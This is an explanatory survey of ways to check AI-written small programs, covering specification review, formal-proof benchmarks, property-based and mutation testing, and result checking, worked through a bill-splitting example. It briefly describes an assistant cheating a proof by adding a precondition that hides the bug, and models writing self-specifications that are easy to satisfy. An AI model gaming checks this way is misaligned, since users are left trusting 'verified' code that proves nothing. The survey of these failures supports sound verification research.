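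Approved examples can help to check the rules. Lahiri suggests changing the output of a correct example and seeing if the specification rejects the result. For 1,000 cents, the correct shares 334, 333 and 333 might become:

- 333, 333 and 333
- 334, 334 and 334
- 335, 333 and 332
- 1,000, 0 and 0

A specification that requires only that the shares add up to the bill catches just the first two of the four changes. Adding the rule that no two shares differ by more than one cent catches all four.

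Another approach is to translate the rules back into ordinary language. Amster and colleagues have one model do this without access to the original request, because a model given "sort a list" tends to describe the rules as sorting even if they specify something else. A second model then compares the translation with the request. For the looser bill-splitting specification, the translation would be "the shares add up to the bill", and the comparison should show that "evenly" is missing.

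The two-model method was tested on specifications in Dafny, a programming language designed for machine-checked proof. Each of the 182 faulty specifications came with a program that passed the proof. The method caught 94.5% of the faulty specifications and accepted 91.7% of the correct ones, for an average of 93.1%. A single model that saw both the request and the specification averaged 84.0%, or 88.9% when given a list of mistakes to look for and harmless differences to ignore. When the second model could also see the specification, the two-model method's advantage almost disappeared with the strongest model tested.

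The comparison can't catch an omission in the request. If the user never mentioned that she covers odd cents herself, the request and the translation will agree but both will be wrong. She could read the translation herself, as in *Dafny as Verification-Aware Intermediate Language for Code Generation* (2025), a prototype in which the user and the model agree on a specification without the user seeing Dafny. This relies on people noticing what a plain-language description leaves out.

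### People who do not program

In Virk and Liu's *Non-programmers Assessing AI-Generated Code* (2025), ten marketing and sales professionals with no professional experience of programming or data science completed eight tasks. They read plain-language accounts of how an AI had analysed sales data, and the researchers made sure each account matched the code. In every task, the researchers warned participants that the AI often made mistakes and had them restate its method in their own words. They also offered the three best performers a $6 bonus on top of the $8 payment.

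The participants found real flaws, including technical ones, but no flaw was caught by everyone, and each of them missed some that could have led to bad decisions. They were better at spotting a mistake in the account than noticing that something was missing from it. Most didn't notice that an analysis of sales spikes ignored holidays, even though they worked in sales and marketing.

In a follow-up with 18 people, Virk and Liu divided the accounts into clear steps. One task asked for the best price between $800 and $1,200, and the AI had tried only $1,000. Five of ten people had noticed this in the original format, and eight of nine did with separate steps. When each step also listed two alternative methods, only four of nine noticed. The alternatives seemed to help in some other tasks, but many participants found them too technical. The groups were small, and the accounts described statistical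 analyses, which are harder to judge than a restaurant bill. Still, the participants had warnings and a reward for finding mistakes, unlike someone who wants a quick script.

The clearest improvement came from making a simple omission visible, which suggests showing users a specific result rather than describing the method. Spreadsheet users in *What It Wants Me To Say* (2023) found it easy to check a few results but thought this was inadequate for tables with thousands of rows. An assistant could choose which few rows to show by finding those where its draft programs give different results.

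### Tired users and rare cases

Every question or example takes some of the user's attention, and a person who asked for a program to save ten minutes won't spend them answering questions. An assistant can ask fewer questions by remembering earlier answers. *Fewer Clarifications, Better Code* (2026) was designed to measure this ability. For example, someone who always pays the leftover cent should only have to say so once. An assistant can also skip a question when it doesn't expect the question to help, as a system in *Interactive Program Synthesis* (2017) did.

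Rare cases are harder, because the user may not think of them until they happen. Suppose the restaurant refunds 1,000 cents, and the user enters −1,000. Dividing that by three gives −333.33, which some programming languages round down to −334 and others cut off at −333, so the drafts may disagree, and the assistant can ask what to do about refunds. If every draft handles the refund in the same wrong way, comparing them won't reveal the problem. Someone else would have to think of refunds, such as a separate tester who reads the request without having seen the code.

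## Benchmarks of machine-checked proof

Program verification, or formal verification, means proving mathematically that a program meets its specification on every permitted input. Until recently this was far too expensive for a small script. *Prediction* (Kleppmann, 2025) gives the example of seL4, an operating system kernel whose 8,700 lines of code took 20 person-years and 200,000 lines of proof to verify, or about half a working day per line of code. At that rate, a thirty-line script would take one expert three weeks. AI models can now prove properties of short programs in a few minutes for around a dollar, although someone still has to supply the right specification.

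### Proving the bill splitter correct

A verified program comes with a contract. Its preconditions must be true before the program runs, and its postconditions must be true when it finishes. Li and Song (2026), in *Natural Language based Specification and Verification*, give the traditional notation:

{*P*} *C* {*Q*}

This means that if *P* is true when program *C* starts, and *C* finishes, then *Q* is true at the end. For the bill splitter, *P* requires a total in whole cents, zero or more, and at least one person. *Q* is the specification used so far, which requires one share per person, in whole cents, with shares that add up to the total and differ by at most one cent. A refund of −1,000 cents violates *P*, so a proof of this contract doesn't cover refunds.

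The correct program divides the total by the number of people, *n*, to get a quotient *q*, rounded down, and a remainder *r*. For 1,000 cents and three people, *q* is 333 and *r* is 1. A loop then charges *q* + 1 cents to each of the first *r* people and *q* cents to everyone else.

The loop is the difficult part, because *n* can be any size and a proof can't go through every size separately. It needs a loop invariant, a statement that is true before the first round and stays true after every round. For this loop, after *i* people, each share so far is *q* or *q* + 1, and

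sum of the shares so far = *i* · *q* + min(*i*, *r*)

The last term, the smaller of *i* and *r*, counts the leftover cents that the program has charged so far. The proof has three steps:

- **Start.** Before the first round, *i* is 0 and nobody has a share. The formula gives 0 · *q* + min(0, *r*) = 0, which is correct.
- **Each round.** If *i* is less than *r*, the next person pays *q* + 1 and min(*i*, *r*) goes up by one. Otherwise the next person pays *q* and min(*i*, *r*) stays at *r*. In both cases the formula remains true for *i* + 1 people.
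- **End.** After the last round *i* equals *n*. A remainder is always smaller than *n*, so the sum is *n* · *q* + *r*, which is the total.

Every share is *q* or *q* + 1, so no two differ by more than a cent. These few lines cover every bill and group size.

The faulty version charges everyone *q*, so its invariant is that the sum equals *i* · *q*. The first two steps still work. At the end the sum is *n* · *q*, which falls short of the total by *r*. No other invariant can help, because the postcondition is false.

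An assistant can cheat, however, by adding the precondition that the total must divide evenly by *n*. Then *r* is always 0 and the faulty program passes. The proof is valid, but it doesn't cover any bill on which the program fails.

### Automatic solvers and Lean

In Dafny, the programmer or an AI model writes the contract and the invariants alongside the code. Dafny turns them into logical conditions like the three steps above, and adds others, such as that the program never divides by zero and that the loop eventually stops. It passes these conditions to an automatic solver, which tries to prove that they hold for all values. Verus does much the same for programs written in Rust.

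The solver often needs annotations to complete a proof. *An Empirical Study of LLM-Generated Specifications for VeriFast* (Fan, Tran and colleagues, 2026) shows a 16-line C function that appends an item to a list. VeriFast, another solver-based tool, needed 34 lines of annotations to verify it. According to Li and Song, a failed proof can mean either that the program is wrong or that the specification lacks an assumption the proof depends on.

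Lean is both a programming language and a proof assistant. A person or an AI model builds the proof in steps, and after each one Lean shows what remains to be proved. A small program called the kernel then checks the finished proof. In *When AI Writes the World’s Software, Who Verifies It?*, Lean's chief architect, Leonardo de Moura (2026), argues that this step-by-step feedback suits AI better than a solver that only passes or fails a program. He adds that solver-based proofs often break when the solver changes. However, a person or model using Lean has to spell out many steps that a solver would find automatically.

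With either kind of tool, the AI that writes the proof doesn't have to be reliable. Kleppmann points out that a hallucinated proof does no harm, because the checker rejects it and the model has to try again.

### Specifications that are too weak

If the only postcondition for a bill-splitting program is that the shares add up to the bill, Dafny or Lean will accept a program that charges the first person everything.

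*DafnyCert* (2026) calls a specification weak if two programs can both meet it and still return different outputs for the same valid input. Running both programs on that input demonstrates the weakness. By this definition, even the full contract for the bill splitter is weak, because one program can charge a leftover cent to the first person and another can charge it to the last. The user may not care who pays it, so a weak specification in this sense isn't always a mistake. If she cares, a rule that leftover cents go to the people listed first would leave only one possible answer.

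Experts write weak specifications too. *DafnyCert* cites a study of three verified distributed systems. Researchers disabled the removal of duplicate requests with a small code change, and the altered program still passed verification.

A model that writes its own specification may write one that is easy to satisfy. In *Self-Spec Verifiable Code Generation* (2026), the model Kimi-K2.7-Code produced verified Rust programs as often with its own specifications as with reference ones, but its own specifications covered far fewer of the requirements. The share of programs that pass verification is therefore a poor measure of how much has been proved about them.

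Specifications can also be wrong. *The Prover Is the Judge* (2026) describes security software that AI agents wrote and verified. One routine, part of an encryption scheme called FrodoKEM, always packed two bits into each number, which is correct for the smallest version of the scheme but wrong for the larger ones. Every proof succeeded, and only tests with known answers for the larger versions exposed the fault.

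### Two benchmarks from 2025 and early 2026

Bursuc, Ehrenborg and colleagues (2025), in *A Benchmark for Vericoding*, coined "vericoding" for having a model write both a program and its proof from a formal specification. Their benchmark has 12,504 specifications. They tested nine models, allowing each five attempts on most tasks and returning the checker's error messages after each failure. The share of tasks that at least one model solved was 82% in Dafny, 44% in Verus and 27% in Lean.

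The tasks differed between languages, so these rates don't show how much harder one language is than another. *AlgoVeri* (Zhao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) made the comparison fairer by using the same 77 classical algorithms, with identical contracts, in all three languages.

| Benchmark | Dafny | Verus | Lean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vericoding, at least one of nine models | 82% | 44% | 27% |
| Vericoding, best single model | 67.5% | 30.9% | 17.9% |
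| AlgoVeri, frontier models | 40.3% | 24.7% | 7.8% |

Part of the gap between the benchmarks comes from pooling nine models, and the rest is probably due to harder tasks. Many of the vericoding tasks came from collections of short programming exercises. By contrast, *LLM-Assisted Verification in Dafny* (2026) notes that the correctness of complex algorithms often depends on subtle properties of their data structures. Such properties make invariants harder to find.

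The languages ranked in the same order in both benchmarks. Zhao and colleagues attribute Dafny's lead to its high-level abstractions and its solver. In Verus, a proof must also account for Rust's memory handling and for limits on the size of numbers. A proof of the bill splitter, for instance, would have to show that no sum grows too large to store. In Lean, the models had to construct the proof explicitly. Repeated attempts helped some models much more than others. Gemini 3 tripled its success rate in Dafny by repairing failed proofs, while GPT-OSS soon stopped improving.

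Bursuc and colleagues also inspected a sample of successful solutions by hand. About 9% had specifications that were too weak, and another 15% had specifications that were poorly translated from another language. So in roughly a quarter of the sample, the model had proved something other than what the task's designers intended.

### Results from autumn 2026

By October 2026, AI models could prove almost everything in benchmarks of this size, provided they received the specification. The clearest example is VeriContest, a set of 1,007 competitive-programming problems in Rust. When its creators published it in May, the best model they tested was GPT-5.5, with one attempt per task:

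| Task | GPT-5.5's success rate |
|---|---|
| Write the program | 92.2% |
| Write the specification | 48.3% |
| Prove a given program against a given specification | 14.0% |
| Do all three from a description | 5.3% |

Five months later, Serbanuta, Xu and colleagues reported in *Solving VeriContest with a Lean-Backed Rust Verifier* (2026) that Claude Opus 5.5 had completed the proof task for every problem. They translated the programs and specifications into Lean, which produced 1,325 theorems. Agents then worked on the proofs but could not change the programs or theorems. The median proof took 3.4 minutes and cost $1.20, and the whole run took about 35 hours and cost $1,792.

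One of the programs reverses the digits of a number by repeatedly moving the last digit of one variable to the end of another. The variables start as 123 and 0, then become 12 and 3, then 1 and 32, then 0 and 321. The invariant Opus found is that finishing the reversal from any of these states gives the same answer, 321. Opus wrote the whole proof, about 150 lines of Lean, in around two minutes.

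The jump from 14% to 100% exaggerates the models' progress, because Opus could revise each proof up to 40 times using Lean's feedback. Serbanuta and colleagues therefore also tried Opus on the original Verus task, using the 50 problems with the longest reference proofs and allowing ten attempts at each. It proved 18 on the first attempt and 49 within ten. The Verus reference proofs were already public, so Opus may have seen some of them in training, but nobody had written Lean proofs of these theorems before.

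Smaller models can do this work too. In a sample of ten theorems, Claude Haiku 5.5 at medium effort and GPT-6.1 Sol each proved all ten, at about $0.48 and $0.40 per theorem respectively, while the older Haiku 4.5 proved none.

Larger and more realistic programs are still harder to verify. Ganguly, Raghunathan and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Lean Theorem Proving for Real-World Code Verification*, built a system that proved or disproved every statement in the 189 tasks of VERINA, an established benchmark of small programs. They then generated new tasks from Rust programs that the system had not seen. The system proved 52.7% of a sample of 2,000 statements within 30 minutes each. The generator can deliberately write false statements, so some of the unproved statements may have been impossible to prove.

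Yao, Holzer and colleagues (2026) report a similar contrast in *Cost-Efficient Theorem Proving via Agent Orchestration in Program Verification*. Their system solved up to 100% of the tasks in single-function benchmarks, but 60.5% in Vero, whose tasks come from whole code repositories. The bill splitter belongs with the single functions, while the web applications that Deng and colleagues audited are closer to the tasks in Vero.

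Writing the specification has become the harder task for small programs. GPT-5.5 wrote an acceptable specification for fewer than half the VeriContest problems, even though those problems have careful descriptions, unlike most requests for a quick script.

### Systems that hide the proof from the user

Several systems hide Dafny from their users. A user describes a program in ordinary language, an AI model writes and verifies it in Dafny, and the system translates the result into a common language such as Python.

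In *Verified but Vacuous*, Vempaty, Sompalle and colleagues (2026) used Claude Opus 4.7 to rebuild one of these, the 2025 prototype mentioned in the previous section. They ran it ten times on each of the 164 short Python problems in the HumanEval benchmark. Dafny accepted 99.1% of the 1,640 programs, but only 5.3% of the accepted programs had any postcondition. For the rest, Dafny had checked little more than that the program would finish and would not break certain basic rules. The prompt they copied from the prototype is a plausible cause, because its example had no postcondition. The example listed some expected results, which Dafny assumes to be true during verification instead of proving them.

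Of the attempts, 92.6% passed the benchmark's ordinary tests and 77.4% passed a stricter set. But at least 355 of the 1,625 programs that Dafny accepted failed the stricter tests, and a user who saw every program labeled "verified" could not have told which ones had failed.

Vempaty and colleagues' own system, VCG, rejects any program whose postconditions don't refer to a separately written specification. They tested it on two sets of Rust problems, again with ten attempts each:

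| | MBPP-Rust | VeriContest (LeetCode problems) |
|---|---|---|
| Attempts | 2,080 | 6,870 |
| Fully verified programs | 1,080 | 1,545 |
| Verified programs that failed hidden tests | 124 (11.5%) | 229 (14.8%) |

Wrong specifications probably caused many of these failures, though some may have come from the translation into Rust or from the tests. On VeriContest, the researchers also checked the specifications of the 1,316 programs that were verified and passed the tests. They converted each postcondition into a small program to check that it accepted right answers and rejected wrong ones, and they compared the preconditions with the reference versions. Only 535 programs, or 7.8% of all attempts, passed these checks too. Most of the others worked, but their proofs established something different from what the problem required.

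This is much better than proving almost nothing, but a verified program that fails one time in seven or nine is still far from the certainty people expect from a proof. The results come from an older model than the one that completed VeriContest's proof task, and newer models may write better specifications.

One remedy is to tell the user exactly what the system proved. Fernanda's *New open tool* introduces lemmafit, which has Claude write an app's logic in a language designed for verification, prove it, and connect it to an ordinary web interface. The user receives guarantees in plain words, such as "Shopping cart quantity can never be negative". Anyone can understand that guarantee and see that it doesn't mention the price. The tool is an early version for new projects, and its announcement gives no success rates.

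*Neuro-Formal Verification* (2026) describes a method for verifying existing programs written in ordinary programming languages. Agents translate the program and its specification for a verifier, then restate the proof using the program's own variable names. The user can check concrete test cases instead of reading formal conditions. The method does not prove that the translations are faithful, so a mistake in them could make the result worthless. Similarly, *From Natural Language to Verified C* (2026) counts a program as a success only if it passes verification and a second check finds that its contract matches the request, but the second check relies on judgement rather than proof.

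### Bounded model checking

An easier method, bounded model checking, looks for violations of a rule within a limited number of steps. The tool writes out each loop a fixed number of times, so it doesn't need an invariant. With a limit of ten rounds, it could check the bill splitter for groups of up to ten people and every total the program can store. It would find that the rounding-down version fails and give an example, such as 1,000 cents split among three people. If it found no violations, groups of more than ten would still be unchecked, which may be acceptable to someone who never dines with more than six people.

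Sun, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Model Checking*, have AI agents prepare the rules and a conventional tool check them. Their example is a short function that reads four bytes of memory without checking that four are available:

1. An agent proposes a precondition, that the function receives a valid-looking address.
2. The tool finds a counterexample in which fewer than four bytes follow that address.
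3. The system looks at the rest of the program and finds no place that calls the function in this way, so it doesn't report a bug.
4. An agent tightens the precondition to require four readable bytes.
5. The tool confirms that the function is now safe, and then checks that every caller meets the new precondition.

Sun and colleagues' system found confirmed defects in heavily tested open-source libraries. It required no handwritten specification, which makes the method attractive for one-off software.

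It mainly catches errors such as reading outside a program's memory or letting a number overflow. Inferring the specification from the code is a risky way to catch wrong answers, because a contract based on the function alone can treat a mistake as intended behaviour. An agent might infer from the faulty bill splitter that each share should be the total divided by *n*, rounded down, and the program would then pass. Sun and colleagues reduce this risk by also examining how the rest of the code uses the function, but a short script may have no other code to examine. The rule that the shares must add up to the total has to come from the user's request or from general knowledge about bills.

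### What lies outside the proof

A proof covers only the code that somebody verified, and assumes that everything underneath that code works correctly. De Moura reports that a general-purpose AI rewrote zlib, a widely used compression library, in Lean and proved that compressing data of up to about a gigabyte and then decompressing it always returns the original. A pair of functions that leave the data unchanged would also satisfy this theorem, but the program passed zlib's existing tests as well, which should rule that out.

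For *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug*, the blogger kirancodes had an AI agent attack this version with over 105 million runs on unusual inputs. The agent found no memory errors in the compiled Lean code, but it found one in the Lean runtime, the supporting code that every Lean program uses. It also found a way to crash the part that opens archive files, which nobody had verified. Proof checkers have faults too. Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) exploited a mismatch between Lean's logic and its compiled code, which Lean's developers have since corrected.

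One-off programs usually have a larger unverified part than a compression library does. Suppose the bill splitter has a proved core and an ordinary web form. If the form reads "10.00" as 10 cents, the core will correctly split the wrong amount. The proof would also still be valid if the page printed the shares beside the wrong names. If the program converts the bill into another currency, it also depends on an exchange-rate service, which may be out of date or change its data format. According to *Toward Practical Deductive Verification* (2025), developers typically check their assumptions about unverified code only by reviewing and testing it.

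A proof of correctness doesn't cover speed either. *AxDafny* (2026) describes a system that verified programs for 52 of 100 medium-difficulty competition problems. When its developers translated the 52 programs into Python and ran the competition's tests, 44 took too long, two ran out of memory and six passed. Speed matters less in a script for splitting a bill than in a competition, but a correct script for renaming photographs could still be too slow to be useful.

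### Is proof cheap enough for a throwaway program?

Kleppmann argues that people have avoided proof because, for most software, bugs cost less than proving their absence, and that AI will reverse this. For a rough calculation at today's prices, suppose a small program has a one-in-ten chance of containing a harmful fault that a proof would expose. A $1.20 proof would then pay for itself if the fault would cost more than $12. A mistake in Else's yearly statement of operating costs could easily cost more than that, but a one-cent error in a bill splitter never would.

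The $1.20 excludes the cost of the specification, which is likely to be larger, since ten minutes of the user's attention may be worth more than that. Kleppmann accepts that defining the specification will become the challenge, and suggests that AI can help by translating between formal and ordinary language. Based on the results from VCG, this help does not yet appear reliable.

De Moura proposes using a slow, obviously correct program as the specification and having the AI prove that a faster one always gives the same answer. This shortcut suits small programs well. For the bill splitter, the slow program could go round the table charging each person one cent at a time until the bill is covered. Most people can see that this is fair, and it also settles who pays the odd cent. The approach works less well for something like a tax calculation, where the slow program would need all the same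 rules as the fast one.

His main hope, though, is for shared software such as cryptography, databases and compression, where one proof benefits every user of the library. One-off programs could gain a good deal from this without proofs of their own, since much of what they do happens inside libraries. The part written for one user would still need checking.

For that part, testing is a strong alternative to proof, since a few hours of automated runs checked against the same rules can make a failure in ordinary use very unlikely. A proof removes the remaining doubt about the verified code, including how it handles bills the tests didn't cover, but tests also exercise the libraries and the runtime. Proof therefore seems most worthwhile for a calculation that someone will keep, run on changing inputs and rely on for large sums. If the program will run only once, a proof about every other possible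 input is of little use, and checking the one answer usually takes less work.

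## Experiments with property-based testing and with checking each answer

Property-based testing checks a program's output on many random inputs against a rule called a property. The rules can be the same ones used in a machine-checked proof, but nobody has to prove them. *QuickCheck* (Claessen and Hughes, 2000) describes the tool that made the method popular. A programmer writes the property as a short function in the language Haskell, and QuickCheck tries it on 100 random inputs by default. Python has a similar library, Hypothesis, which AI agents have used in several recent experiments. *Property-based testing in Python* (de Oliveira, Corgozinho and colleagues, 2026) examined 367 property-based tests from 244 projects and found that they tend to be short, with a median length of 14 lines.

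### Finding the missing cent

For the bill splitter that rounds down, a test has four steps:

1. Someone states a property, in this case that the shares add up to the bill.
2. A generator produces random inputs, such as a total of up to 100,000 cents and a group of one to ten people.
3. The tool runs the program on each input and checks the property. If the first input is 48,317 cents among seven people, the program returns 6,902 cents each. That adds up to only 48,314, so the property fails.
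4. The tool shrinks the failing input by trying simpler ones and keeping any that still fail. One cent among seven people fails, because everyone pays nothing, and so does one cent between two. Zero cents passes, and so does a group of one, so the tool stops and reports one cent between two people.

About seven in ten inputs of this kind leave a remainder, so the test will almost certainly find the fault within a few runs. Few people would spot what is wrong with seven shares of 6,902 cents, but shrinking reduces the failure to a bill of one cent split between two people who each pay nothing, which anyone can see is wrong.

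The test finds nothing if the generator draws only bills that divide evenly. A generator can easily produce mostly unhelpful inputs, as Claessen and Hughes show with a function that inserts an item into a sorted list. They tested it by generating random lists and discarding the unsorted ones. The function passed 100 tests, but 81 of the lists had at most one item, because a short random list is much more likely to be sorted than a long one. They recommend a generator that builds sorted lists directly.

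### Kinds of property

Naziri, Qin and colleagues (2026), in *A Multi-Domain Study on the Effectiveness of LLMs at Writing Property-Based Tests*, had an AI agent write tests for ten large programs, including the database PostgreSQL and the compiler Clang. An AI model then classified 500 of the tests by the main thing each one checked. (A second model agreed on the broad kind for 82% of the 100 tests it rechecked.)

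| Kind of property | Example for the bill splitter | Share of the agent's tests |
|---|---|---|
| Invariant: a rule that a single output must satisfy | The shares add up to the bill | 47.5% |
| Metamorphic relation: how the output must change when the input does | One more cent on the bill raises exactly one share, by one cent | 21.3% |
| Comparison with another program | The shares match those from a slow program that charges one cent at a time | 19.3% |
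| Round trip: undoing a step restores the original | Reading "10.00" and printing it again gives "10.00" | 3.5% |

Most of the remaining tests checked that the program rejects invalid input.

Metamorphic relations are useful when nobody knows the right answer, because they only compare two runs. If the bill rises from 1,000 to 1,001 cents, the rounding-down program still charges three people 333 cents each, which violates the relation in the table. Other relations would miss the fault, such as the rule that adding three cents to the bill should raise all three shares by one cent, because the faulty program does raise each share from 333 to 334. The check suggested earlier for the Willoughby–Hoye scripts is also a metamorphic relation, since it requires the result to stay the same when the order of the files changes.

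For a comparison, the agent can write the second program itself. When testing cronie, which runs jobs on a computer at set times, the agent wrote a 92-line model of the rules in the manual. The model's results differed from cronie's own list of upcoming runs, which included a run at midnight on Monday for a job set for every second day of the week, starting on Sunday. A comparison works less well if both programs share a mistake, as separately generated programs often do. A round-trip test has a similar weakness, because it passes if one part of a program reads "10.00" as 10 cents and another part prints 10 cents as "10.00".

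### Would the tests notice a fault?

Mutation testing helps to tell whether a program passes its tests because it is right or because the tests are too weak. A tool makes small deliberate changes to the program, each producing a "mutant", and counts how many mutants the tests catch. The table shows four mutants of the correct bill splitter, which divides 1,001 cents among three people into 334, 334 and 333.

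| Change to the program | Shares | Do they add up? | Do they differ by at most one cent? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Charges the extra cent to one person too many | 334, 334, 334 | No | Yes |
| Never charges an extra cent | 333, 333, 333 | No | Yes |
| Charges all the extra cents to the first person | 335, 333, 333 | Yes | No |
| Charges the extra cents to the last people instead of the first | 333, 334, 334 | Yes | Yes |

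A test that checks only the sum catches two of the four mutants, and one that checks both rules catches three. The remaining mutant meets the specification, so someone has to decide whether the tests have a gap or the difference is harmless.

A simpler measure, code coverage, is how much of the program the tests run. A test that splits 1,001 cents three ways and checks only that there are three shares runs every line but catches none of the mutants. *Etna* (2026), which describes a platform for comparing property-testing tools, uses mutation testing instead of coverage because higher coverage doesn't always lead to finding more bugs. *Can Large Language Models Write Good Property-Based Tests?* (2023) proposes altering the program's output instead of its code.

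According to *Teralizer* (2025), mutation testing assumes that real faults are small departures from a correct program and that tests which catch simple faults also catch more complex ones. The first assumption is doubtful for one-off software, because a program may lack something that the user forgot to mention, such as the tip. Tests based on the same request could catch every mutant without revealing the omission.

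*An Empirical Evaluation of Property-Based Testing in Python* (Ravi and Coblenz, 2025) used mutation testing on the test suites of 40 projects. On average, each property test found about 50 times as many mutants as the average unit test, which typically checks a small piece of code on inputs that a programmer has chosen. This compares single tests, so it doesn't show that a few property tests are better than a large suite of unit tests. Property tests presumably have this advantage partly because each one runs on many inputs, but the first 20 inputs were enough to find 76% of the mutants they caught.

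The most effective tests in the study looked for exceptions (errors that stop a program), checked the type of a result, or checked that a collection contained certain items. They were over 19 times as effective as other kinds. This may be because artificial changes to code often make it crash or return the wrong type of value. By contrast, of the 180 bugs that Naziri and colleagues reported in real programs, 24 were crashes, hangs or uncaught exceptions, and the other 156 were wrong results. Established programs have probably had most of their crashing bugs fixed already. Even so, the user of a one-off program would notice a crash without any test, so properties that catch wrong results seem more valuable.

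Running more random inputs eventually stops helping. Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Verification for LLM Code Generation*, give an approximate upper limit on the chance that a set of tests exposes a faulty program, however many tests it contains:

1 − (1 − *p*)^(1/*ρ*)

Here *p* is the average chance that one test exposes the fault, and *ρ* measures how strongly the tests' successes are correlated. They are correlated because inputs from one generator tend to resemble each other. If *p* is 5% and *ρ* is 0.02, the limit is 1 − 0.95^50, or about 92%. A hundred independent tests with the same *p* would reach 99%. Ma and colleagues tested this on 1,840 programming problems, with an average of 37 incorrect human solutions each, and found that detection levelled off below 100%, as the formula predicts. The 3/*n* rule still holds, because it concerns only inputs like those the tests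 drew. Someone who wants to find more faults should change the kind of input.

### Properties written by AI agents

In the 2023 study that proposed altering outputs, only about 41% of the best model's tests ran without error and passed on the library they were testing. Maaz, DeVoe and colleagues (2025), in *Agentic Property-Based Testing*, used an agent based on Claude Opus 4.1 that could revise its own tests. The agent read a module's code and documentation, proposed properties, and wrote and ran the tests. When a test failed, it assessed whether the program or the test was wrong, then wrote a bug report or revised the test.

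The agent examined 933 modules from 100 Python packages and wrote 984 reports. Maaz and colleagues reviewed 50, drawn at random from the 80% that an AI model had scored highest. They judged 56% to be valid bugs (95% confidence interval 42% to 70%) and 32% to be both valid and worth reporting. Eighteen of the 21 reports with the top score under a revised scoring system were valid. The cost was about $10 per valid bug.

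One of the bugs was in NumPy, a widely used numerical library, where a function that should never return a negative number sometimes did. In another package, a function for cutting a collection into chunks returned the first chunk repeatedly. The agent found this bug by checking whether the chunks could be joined back into the original collection.

Some reports were wrong because the agent didn't know what the programmer intended. For example, the agent reported that a function for calculating Easter sometimes returned a date that wasn't a Sunday. The maintainers replied that this was intended, because the function can also use the older Julian calendar. Even the two human reviewers often disagreed about the 50 reports before discussing them. The owner of a one-off program can say what they intended if the assistant asks.

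Naziri and colleagues used almost the same instructions with a newer model, Claude Opus 5. They checked 30 of the test failures by hand and found that nine were real bugs and 21 were false alarms. In a longer search, an AI agent discarded what it judged to be false alarms, and the researchers read and reproduced each remaining bug before reporting it. Of the 180 bugs they reported, maintainers had confirmed 109 by publication and rejected three. Other people had independently reported 44 of the confirmed bugs, so 65 were new. Filtering failures this carefully works, but the owner of a small script is unlikely to do it.

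Generating the tests cost about $2.20 for each feature of a program, a price that would suit many small programs. Finding good properties may be harder, because 78% of the agent's tests checked properties stated in the documentation, and a one-off program usually has no documentation apart from the user's request.

These studies can't show how many bugs the agents missed, because nobody knows how many there were. For *PBT-Bench*, Jing, Wang and colleagues (2026) planted 365 bugs in 40 Python libraries. Each bug broke a documented rule but rarely showed up on ordinary random inputs. They asked each model either for a test that fails because of a bug or for property tests covering the documentation. The request for property tests also explained the main kinds of property.

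| Model | Bugs found with the first request | Bugs found with the second request |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 76.7% | 83.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 39.3% | 81.2% |
| Qwen 3.6 Plus | 53.5% | 78.0% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 64.2% | 61.0% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 50.1% | 42.1% |

Opus 4.8 did badly on the first request because it usually stopped after finding one bug, which was a fair reading of the request. A shorter version of the second request, without the explanation of properties, worked just as well for Opus. Jing and colleagues think the better results came from the instruction to cover the whole specification. A user who asks an assistant to test every rule in the request may therefore get much better tests than one who asks it to look for a bug.

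When property tests missed a bug, the generator was often the cause. In about 31% of the misses that the researchers examined, the test discarded the inputs that would have triggered the bug, and in another 31% its range of values was too narrow. An agent testing the bill splitter might exclude negative totals to keep its tests simple, and then never discover that the program mishandles refunds.

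### Using a failed property to repair the program

The assistant that receives a failing example can use it to correct the program. He, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *PGS*, divide this work between two AI agents:

1. The first agent writes a program.
2. The second writes properties as executable checks, and discards any that contradict the example results supplied with the problem.
3. It generates inputs and runs the program on them with the checks built in.
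4. If a check fails, it picks the shortest failing input and tells the first agent which property the program violated.
5. The first agent revises the program, and the cycle repeats up to five times.

The table shows the share of problems Claude Sonnet 4 solved in three benchmarks. Self-Debug is an earlier method of repairing programs, also limited to five attempts.

| Benchmark | First attempt | Self-Debug | PGS |
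|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval (short functions) | 97.2% | 98.5% | 99.1% |
| LiveCodeBench (competition problems) | 63.1% | 72.8% | 75.5% |
| CodeContests (competition problems) | 42.1% | 49.9% | 55.9% |

Newer models would start from higher scores, and most of the gain was on problems much harder than a typical one-off script. The effect on silent failures, where a program runs normally but gives a wrong answer, is more relevant. In one analysis, 25.3% of the original programs failed this way. Adding the checks, without repairing anything, reduced this to 12.6%, because half of those programs now stopped with an error. A user who never asks for a repair would still benefit, since they would see an error message instead of a plausible wrong number.

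He and colleagues also found that short failing inputs help models as well as people. On easy LiveCodeBench problems, the shortest failing input raised the success rate by an average of 13.2 percentage points across three models, compared with 9.1 for the longest.

The method relies on checking being easier than programming. On 100 LiveCodeBench problems, the model DeepSeek-R1-32B wrote a correct program for 63% and verified solutions accurately for 87%. On the hard problems, where the gap was widest, the figures were 32% and 76%. Discarding properties that contradicted the supplied examples raised the overall accuracy of checking to 93%. A request for a one-off program seldom includes such examples, but outputs the user approved could serve the same purpose. Who writes the checks also matters, because a builder may repeat its own misunderstanding in them.

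### When only one answer has to be right

The bill splitter that rounds down is faulty, but if three people use it once to split 900 cents, it correctly charges them 300 each. They can confirm this by adding up the shares, without testing the program.

Computer scientists call this result checking. Schoolchildren do it when they check a subtraction by adding. *Designing Programs that Check Their Work* (Blum and Kannan, 1995) brought the idea to wide attention, mainly for programs that return only their ordinary output. Some answers are hard to check from the output alone, so McConnell, Mehlhorn and colleagues argue in *Certifying Algorithms* (2010) that programs should also produce a witness, a piece of evidence that makes the answer easy to check.

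Suppose a host wants to seat guests at two tables so that no two people who have quarrelled sit together. If a program replies only that this is impossible, the host cannot tell whether it is right. A certifying program returns either a seating plan or a ring of an odd number of guests, each of whom has quarrelled with the next. If Ann has quarrelled with Ben, Ben with Carla and Carla with Ann, no plan can work, because people would have to alternate between the two tables all the way round the ring, which is impossible with an odd number.

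The program finds its evidence while trying to seat people. It puts one guest at the first table, everyone who has quarrelled with that guest at the second, everyone who has quarrelled with those people at the first, and so on. If two people at the same table have quarrelled, the program traces the chain of quarrels that led to each. The two chains, joined by the quarrel between the pair, contain the odd ring.

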